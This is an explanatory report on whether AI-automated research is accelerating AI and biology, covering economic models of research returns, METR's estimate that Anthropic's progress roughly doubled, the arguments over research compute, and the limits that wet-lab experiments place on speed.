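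These figures come from treating research effort as a single input that automation can multiply. Ho and Whitfill also calculated the returns with experiments as a separate input and the number of chips fixed. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, from which Ho and Whitfill estimated, after some adjustments, that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, holding compute fixed then leaves only a third of the returns. This lowers the estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Even if labour and compute had equal shares, none of the three estimates would stay above 1.

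Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came from work on images. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by about 2.3, while algorithms improved threefold. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending gives an *r* of about 0.95 before any correction for fixed chips. But OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, especially in universities, where inputs have grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*.

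A newer model suggests that the outcome is uncertain even without a shortage of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the standard equation combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Neither can replace the other. Many first-year students can't do the work of one outstanding researcher, and a brilliant AI can't do all the work if it needs too much compute to run many copies. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

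Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the model's simulations. The speed of efficiency progress matters most: none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out experimental compute. Multiplying the efficiency return of 1.07 by a labour share of a half or a third would put it well below 1, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs.

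Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the condition that growth can reach infinity in a finite time, as the simplest equations predict, only if the time needed to complete one feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. A loop that includes even a day of training can't meet that condition unless the training keeps getting shorter. Progress could still be faster than exponential even if the condition isn't met.

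### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues against a runaway acceleration. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He says that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large gains in what AI does for researchers have brought much smaller gains in progress, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

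Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calculation gives a much smaller gap. They estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 9% to research effort, against a threshold of 15%, so the loop is too weak by a factor of about 1.7. The choice of survey can explain much of the difference between the two calculations. The 9% estimate relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, whereas METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. If labour is half of research effort, METR's figures imply an increase of 1% to 2% per point, which makes the loop seven to fourteen times too weak.

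Both surveys record people's guesses about themselves and average over a period when the models were changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing, and Jaffe and Sherburn's rising compute multipliers are consistent with this, so the present gap may be narrower than the average over that period.

Naam's suggestion that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace is harder to dismiss. If ideas get harder to find, a company whose staff and chips stopped growing would slow down. Some of AI's contribution would then go into preventing that slowdown, so progress could stay steady even while AI did a great deal of the work. The loop would also have to grow considerably before anyone outside the company saw an acceleration. Naam acknowledges he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he calls for better data.

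### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would vary the inputs deliberately. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute between teams inside an AI company, and Whitfill and Wu also plan trials of this kind. Random assignment avoids the main problem with the four-laboratory data, in which wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together.

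Company-scale trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. One is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The CES formula shows why the answers might not help much.

| Change, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.33× | 1.38× | 1.41× | 1.47× |
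| 100 times the labour | 2.0× | 3.9× | 10× | 35× |

With equal shares, a manager would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 47% gain to tell whether there is a hard ceiling. That would be difficult in an experiment that doubled real teams' inputs, because luck alone could easily make one team's results 10% better than another's. At a hundred times the labour, the predictions differ so much that even a rough experiment could distinguish them.

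Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in the trial, since a company can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents but not a hundred times as many people. An experimenter could set the same research problem at several levels of thinking and chip time, and measure how much extra thinking makes up for each cut in chip time. TasteVal's comparison of reasoning settings was a small step in this direction. If the agents lacked the judgement to use the extra thinking, the trial would make compute look less replaceable than it is.

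Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to take methods that succeeded in small training runs, test them in progressively larger ones, and record how many still work. This would show directly whether useful experiments have to grow with the models, which Whitfill and Wu's two answers depend on. It would also show whether AI agents given many small runs had found anything of value, which is hard to tell from success on a small model alone. But checking a method at the largest scale takes a training run of that size. Only a handful of companies can afford one, and they seldom publish which methods worked in small runs but failed in larger ones.

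## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

No AI company has published a trial that varies labour and compute. The closest substitute is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which compares how fast the company's models improve now with how fast they improved before AI did much of the research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team of about 2.5 full-time equivalents studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the team could apply to both public and unreleased models.

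METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when models from every developer are included.

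METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the 1.9 comes from scores catching up with the models' actual ability. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less reliable.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. It is uncertain how well this carries over to messier real-world work. Anthropic's models also score close to full marks on a growing number of benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

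*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, so outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Adding recent internal models raised the acceleration estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

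METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

Benchmark scores can accelerate because the type of model changes, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they also raised the baseline rate.

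According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the measured speedup therefore comes from people working with AI.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

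### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

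*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the details about bottlenecks, a reader can't tell whether METR thinks better thinking will replace experiments or expects Anthropic to get enough chips to run more of them. Those details would have been the most useful evidence on how far experiments limit research.

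Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses three steps to estimate the labour speedup that would explain the doubled pace. The estimate does not require the redacted evidence.

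The first step separates progress in algorithms from growth in training compute. Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on *effective compute*, the product of training compute and the compute multipliers that researchers discover, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress and training compute one-third. If the total rate of progress doubles from 1 to 2 and training compute still contributes the same 1/3, algorithms must contribute 5/3 instead of 2/3, so they must improve 2.5 times as fast. If the old split was half and half, they must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused.

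The second step assumes that labour and experimental compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and that experimental compute grew no faster than before. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the company's staff still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months, the labour speedup needed may be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

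The 10 refers to working speed, not headcount. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same result by hiring any number of people.

The second step depends most on the weight given to labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt puts the weight at 0.55 and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much labour each version requires when experimental compute stays on its old path. The last two rows use the CES formula with equal shares.

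| Assumption | Algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour weight 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |
| Labour weight 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| Labour weight 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| Labour weight 0.3 | 10× | 21× | 39× |
| CES, σ = 0.71 | 5.2× | 11× | 22× |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | no amount | no amount | no amount |

Kwa's figure of about 3.5, from the first section, is in the first column because it refers to research progress alone. Greenblatt's 5.3 comes from the same formula but is the labour needed to double overall AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

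The bottom row would be the most important result if Cotra's assumption about experiments were right. With a σ of 0.5, more thinking alone could not make algorithms improve even twice as fast, so a doubling of overall progress would rule out a ceiling that low.

### Counting the chips that ran the experiments

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for testing their ideas becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to add chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a cause, but that finding doesn't cover research compute.

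Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour *K* times as productive. One more chip is then worth *K*^0.55 times as much. Adding chips lowers that value, because there are fewer ideas to test per chip. If the price of chips stays the same, it is worth adding them until research compute has also grown *K*-fold. Research effort then grows by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of that growth and compute 45%.

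Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%. It attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

This would lower the labour speedup required in Cotra's chain from the 5.3 in the table to 2.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour and compute each have to grow only 2.5-fold.

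The answer depends on the weights and on how far research compute kept up with labour. In the next table, the middle columns show AI's share of the combined gain from AI and extra compute. The last column is the full-growth case multiplied by METR's 80%.

| Labour weight | Compute grew by a third as many doublings as labour | Compute grew as much as labour | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if compute grew as much |
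|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88% | 70% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 79% | 55% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 30% | 24% |

If research compute fully kept up, AI accounts for more than half of the total acceleration only when labour's weight is above about 0.63. Tadepalli thinks the true weight is more likely below 0.55 than above it, because AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. A lower weight reduces AI's share in this calculation, but it raises the labour speedup required in Cotra's chain.

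The weakest assumption is that chips cost the same no matter how many the company wants. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the joint gain would reach 80% if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

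Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to move chips quickly enough. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since frontier laboratories probably reconsider their compute allocation every month.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. In the case where labour and research compute both grew 2.5-fold, Greenblatt's weights imply that the extra labour alone would have made algorithms improve about 1.66 times as fast, and the extra compute alone about 1.51 times. Together they make improvement 2.5 times as fast, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. METR may have credited AI with the whole increase because the extra chips became worth buying only after AI had made ideas easier to generate, a reading Tadepalli considers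 possible. That is a reasonable account of what started the acceleration, but it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed with fewer chips.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys could in principle show which of these labour speedups is right. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, who compared their output with and without AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models, close to the 10 that Cotra's chain requires.

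Greenblatt objects that "four times as productive" can mean very different things. It could mean that everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many people would, which is worth much less. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is worth even less if people choose work that AI makes easy.

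In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, which is an enormous speedup by the last definition. But Anthropic had long put off this sort of clean-up, so the company evidently didn't think it was worth four years of an engineer's time.

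In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's staff were working only about 1.55 times as fast in the first sense, and 1.75 times as fast on engineering alone. The formula that gives the 5.3 can convert each estimate into a speedup of overall progress, assuming that experimental compute stays on its previous trend and that ideas don't get harder to find.

| Estimate | Labour speedup | Implied speedup of AI progress |
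|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4× | 1.75× |
| Cotra's chain, autumn 2026 | 10× | 2.7× |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12× | 2.9× |
| Anthropic's spring estimate of what a doubling would need | about 40× | 5.4× |

The autumn staff reports imply more progress than METR measured. Staff may be overestimating, or ideas may have become harder to find, as Cotra assumes. Experiments may also be harder to replace than the formula allows.

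The last row comes from Anthropic's statement in the spring that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. That would require a weight on labour of only about 0.25. A few months later, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with staff reporting an uplift of 12 times instead of 40. This suggests that Anthropic had overestimated how much experiments slow progress, or that more research compute accounted for some of the gain.

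Greenblatt also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. METR (2026) had similar objections to an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report. METR said that the sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It added that its own past research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

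Trials avoid this problem but have others. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025. Its results were unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

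One solution is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Only active human work counted toward these times, so this is a speedup in labour, and it was measured on a single task with quick feedback.

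### Code and compute

Output per person has risen much faster than any estimate of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

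Kwa writes that, under standard assumptions, the figure implies researchers are more than twice as productive, but gives reasons why this might not be true. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may speed up the writing of low-stakes code by more than 20 times, but that code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Because they enjoy coding with AI, researchers may also be writing code that contributes little.

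Compute figures are better evidence on experiments, because AI systems doing research compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

If thinking and experiments were strong complements, a company should shift its compute from thinking to experiments as thinking takes less compute. OpenAI shifted in the other direction, which suggests that extra thinking was worth more than the experiments it displaced. But the models also became able to do tasks they had previously failed at, and that would raise thinking's share of compute whatever the value of σ.

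Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026).

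If those two figures cover comparable work, Claude-led projects use less than half as much compute as their share of the work would suggest. Anthropic may be giving AI the projects whose experiments need little compute and giving people the ones that need more. The two figures may also use different definitions of AI's role.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is getting better at choosing what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how each session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.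 The improvement between models is better evidence of progress. Better choices could reduce the number of experiments needed, since a researcher who takes fewer wrong turns runs fewer of them.

### How growing compute hides a limit

Doubling labour and experiments together doubles research effort in both the Cobb-Douglas and the CES formulas, whatever the value of σ. As long as research compute grows as fast as labour, a laboratory facing a hard ceiling progresses as fast as one without a ceiling. Their rates of progress differ only when compute grows more slowly than labour. METR's doubled pace therefore can't show that experiments don't limit research without data on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew.

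Anthropic has had the money to increase its research compute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the company's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. But research compute doesn't necessarily grow in line with revenue, and it would help explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

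Comments from Anthropic's staff fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said the team was no longer short of code, only of ideas and compute. These comments show that the bottleneck has moved, but not how much the new one limits research. A researcher whose coding took almost no effort would notice the wait for chips even if extra thinking could still make up for much of it.

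How long the acceleration can last also depends on where the extra chips came from. Anthropic can't keep moving chips into research from training or serving customers indefinitely, but it can keep buying more for as long as its revenue and the supply of chips allow. Cotra's most dramatic extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, would be harder to defend if much of the gain so far came from a one-time shift of chips into research.

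Tadepalli concludes that if research compute caused much of the acceleration, regulatory limits on it would be more effective than METR's 80% suggests. In the example where labour and compute both grew 2.5-fold, keeping research compute on its old path would have left algorithms improving 1.66 times as fast as before. Overall progress would then have been about 1.4 times its old pace instead of double. Anthropic could help test this by publishing its research compute for each quarter since 2024. The July figures cover a single week and give only shares of an unstated total.

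## Wet labs: results in days to months

A company can rent more chips when it is short of experimental compute, but a biologist testing a new protein has to wait for cells to grow and make it before measuring it. AI can still shorten this work a great deal, because cell growth takes up only a small part of a project's time in most laboratories.

### One round of protein engineering

Protein engineers change a protein's chain of amino acids so that, for example, it binds more tightly to a target or speeds up a reaction. They design variants, order DNA that encodes them, put it into cells (usually bacteria), and grow the cells to produce the proteins. Then they measure how well each variant works, a step called the *assay*, and analyse the results to plan the next round.

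| Step | Time | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | weeks or months for a specialist; 24 to 48 hours for Claude | labour |
| Order DNA | days to weeks | logistics |
| Build | a few days | labour, plus overnight growth |
| Grow cells | overnight, then about a day to make the protein | biology |
| Assay | minutes per sample on the instrument | equipment and queues |
| Analyse | about 20 minutes for Claude; four days for one laboratory's report | labour and queues |

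The design times come from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed *binders*, small proteins that latch onto a target, for 15 targets. The models chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran specialised design programs and screened the candidates by computer. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two companies that made and tested the designs, says that just setting up a structure-prediction program could once take hours of debugging.

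The laboratory work still takes weeks. Suppose design used to take four weeks and testing takes three. Cutting design to two days shortens the round from seven weeks to about 3.3, a speedup of 2.1 times. Instant design would raise the speedup only to 2.3 times.

However, much of the delay in testing comes from queues and shipping. In the same Anthropic report, a contract laboratory analysed a drug-like compound with two instruments. The runs took about three and ten minutes, but the finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude Opus 5 analysed the raw files in 23 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed a follow-up check that the laboratory had run three days after the first measurement. Acting on such a suggestion at once could have saved most of that delay.

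*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by ordinary methods. Its team thought better planning could cut the six months to two, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks. If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the six months was spent on shipping, scheduling and idle time.

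In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues came closer to that pace. They connected machine learning and language models to a *biofoundry*, a laboratory where robots build and test biological parts. According to a summary by CABBI (2025), an American bioenergy research centre, the system ran two enzymes through four rounds in four weeks, using fewer than 500 variants of each. One enzyme became 16 times as active and the other 26 times.

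A laboratory this fast has less room to speed up. If cells need two days to grow, eliminating everything else would make a seven-day round 3.5 times as fast and a six-week round 21 times as fast.

Costs vary just as much. Anthropic allowed each 48-hour design session up to 12,500 hours on H100 chips. At the $2 an hour used earlier, that is at most $25,000 for roughly 400 designs, or about $60 each. Some tests cost far less than that, and others far more.

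### Self-driving laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* chooses, runs and analyses experiments without waiting for a person between rounds. A robotic laboratory that only carries out a fixed list of experiments doesn't qualify, because its results don't affect which experiments it runs next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs and used each set of results to pick the next compounds. An earlier robot, Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. Both robots predate today's language models.

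Developers of these laboratories often report an *acceleration factor*. This is the number of experiments, or the time, that a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by what the self-driving laboratory needs. If random search finds a good enough catalyst after 120 experiments and the self-driving laboratory finds one after 20, the factor is 6.

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 speedups from 16 publications on AI and automation in research. Most were either below 3 times or much higher, above 10 times for physical work and above 50 times for cognitive work. They cite estimates of 10 to 100 times for self-driving laboratories.

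These numbers depend heavily on the baseline. In one case, a robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. Each was supposed to take half a day by hand, so the robot was about 40 times as fast. But each batch of 16 took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as a chemist would need for one experiment. The whole speedup came from running experiments side by side, which gave a factor of 16, and working through the night, which gave a factor of about 2.7. The robot would be only about 10 times as fast as a chemist who ran four experiments at once.

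Another projection multiplies four gains: 2x from robotics, 5–20x from choosing experiments better, 2–3x from continuous operation and up to 100x from making the process itself faster. The first three alone give a 20–120x gain. When each test depends on the last, choosing experiments better is the most useful of these because it reduces the number of rounds.

A large speedup in one step can also shrink over a whole project. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a cloud laboratory (one that customers operate remotely through software) that claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. The company reports that time to publication fell from 1.96 years to one year, a factor of about 2.

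Programming robots for a single small project can take longer than doing the work by hand. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that users also find automated laboratories hard to troubleshoot remotely and awkward for exploratory research that often changes direction.

### GPT-5 and a robot laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran one of the largest closed-loop studies so far. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tried to make *cell-free protein synthesis* cheaper. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, energy sources and the contents of broken-up bacteria, so researchers don't have to grow new cells for each test.

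GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres. One plate tested 78 recipes four times each, alongside controls. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow of the fluorescent protein that formed. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next plates.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
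| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked from general knowledge, with no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 used the data from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | staff added some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record; staff improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | similar to round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against an expert rubric |

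The project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in six months. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the new record took three rounds and two months after GPT-5 got the paper and the software.

Those three rounds took about 20 days each, and a 20-hour incubation is only about 4% of that, so biology was probably not the main limit on the pace. Some plates ran for 6 hours with shaking, while others stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy. Staff had to buy and prepare ingredients, make new cell extract, write the programs that controlled the robots, load the robots and fix dispensing problems.

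At the previous record's price of $1,676 a litre, the ingredients for 150,000 wells of this size would cost only about $5,000, excluding plastic plates, pipette tips, waste and the robots. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables cost an autonomous laboratory more than staff do. Thinking harder about each plate would therefore save materials, and the savings grow with the price of the ingredients.

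The study doesn't show how much GPT-5 itself contributed. Nobody gave the same plates to human experts or to a standard optimisation program, so an acceleration factor can't be calculated. Performance jumped in round 4, when GPT-5 received new tools, new data and the record-holders' paper, and the staff improved two ingredients. Any of these could have caused most of the jump.

Yields in the plates also did not reliably predict yields in larger volumes. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Another recipe matched it in the tube but produced 0.72 in the plate. So although the robots could screen thousands of recipes, staff had to retest the best ones by hand in tubes to find the winner. When the team tried one of the leading recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard gel test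 detected only six.

### When a prediction replaces an experiment

The largest savings come from not having to run the experiment. A protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts this shape from the protein's amino-acid sequence. King reports that the public database of its predictions covers more than 200 million proteins.

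Researchers now use these structures where they would once have needed measurements. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna's laboratory searched AlphaFold structures for unknown members of the Cas13 family, enzymes from bacterial CRISPR defence systems. The usual method, which looks for similar sequences, can miss distant relatives whose sequences have changed while their shapes stayed alike.

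AlphaFold succeeded partly because it learned from decades of measured structures, which gave it many examples of exactly what it had to predict. A predicted structure can also help researchers choose what to study next, even if some details are wrong. A drug developer deciding whether to inject a protein into people can tolerate much less error.

Predicting whether a newly designed protein will bind to its target is harder. In Anthropic's test, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. The best arm reached 35%, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical, but about two-thirds of its designs still failed after passing every computer screen. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind, and the models could not predict this. On another difficult target, one model succeeded where the generally stronger one failed.

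Better prediction reduces the number of tests per success. At a hit rate of 12.5%, a laboratory tests eight designs for every binder it finds, and at 35% it tests about three. This saves money but may not save time, because the laboratory tests all the designs together.

A higher hit rate saves time on hard targets, where a whole round can fail. If 1% of designs bind, a round of 30 has a 26% chance of containing a binder, and finding one takes almost four rounds on average. At 5%, the chance is 79% and the average falls to about 1.3 rounds. With three-week rounds, the higher rate saves nearly eight weeks on average.

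Anthropic notes that a strong binder is only the start of making something like a drug, and that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of medicine. Even if a model predicted binding perfectly, each later question, such as whether the protein is stable in blood or harms healthy cells, would still need its own test data.

### 950 agents and one unknown enzyme system

Prediction and search can also create more laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a search for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use them as tools, and an unfamiliar one might do something new.

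According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They started with nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and then focused on 20. They used about 210 million tokens, or roughly a thousand per starting enzyme.

One AI agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an odd enzyme from a *phage*, a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that an ordinary software pipeline would have missed the repeats. Such pipelines sort sequences by features people chose beforehand, and these repeats were not among them. A human expert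 could have spotted them but could not read billions of sequences.

The system resembles CRISPR, which stores repeated DNA and uses short RNA copies to guide an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's human scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of separate RNAs during a phage infection. As of early October, nobody yet knew what the system was for. Researchers still have to find out what the RNAs recognise and what the neighbouring gene does, and speeding up the 21-hour search would not answer those questions.

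The discovery is in dispute. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen expert, said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

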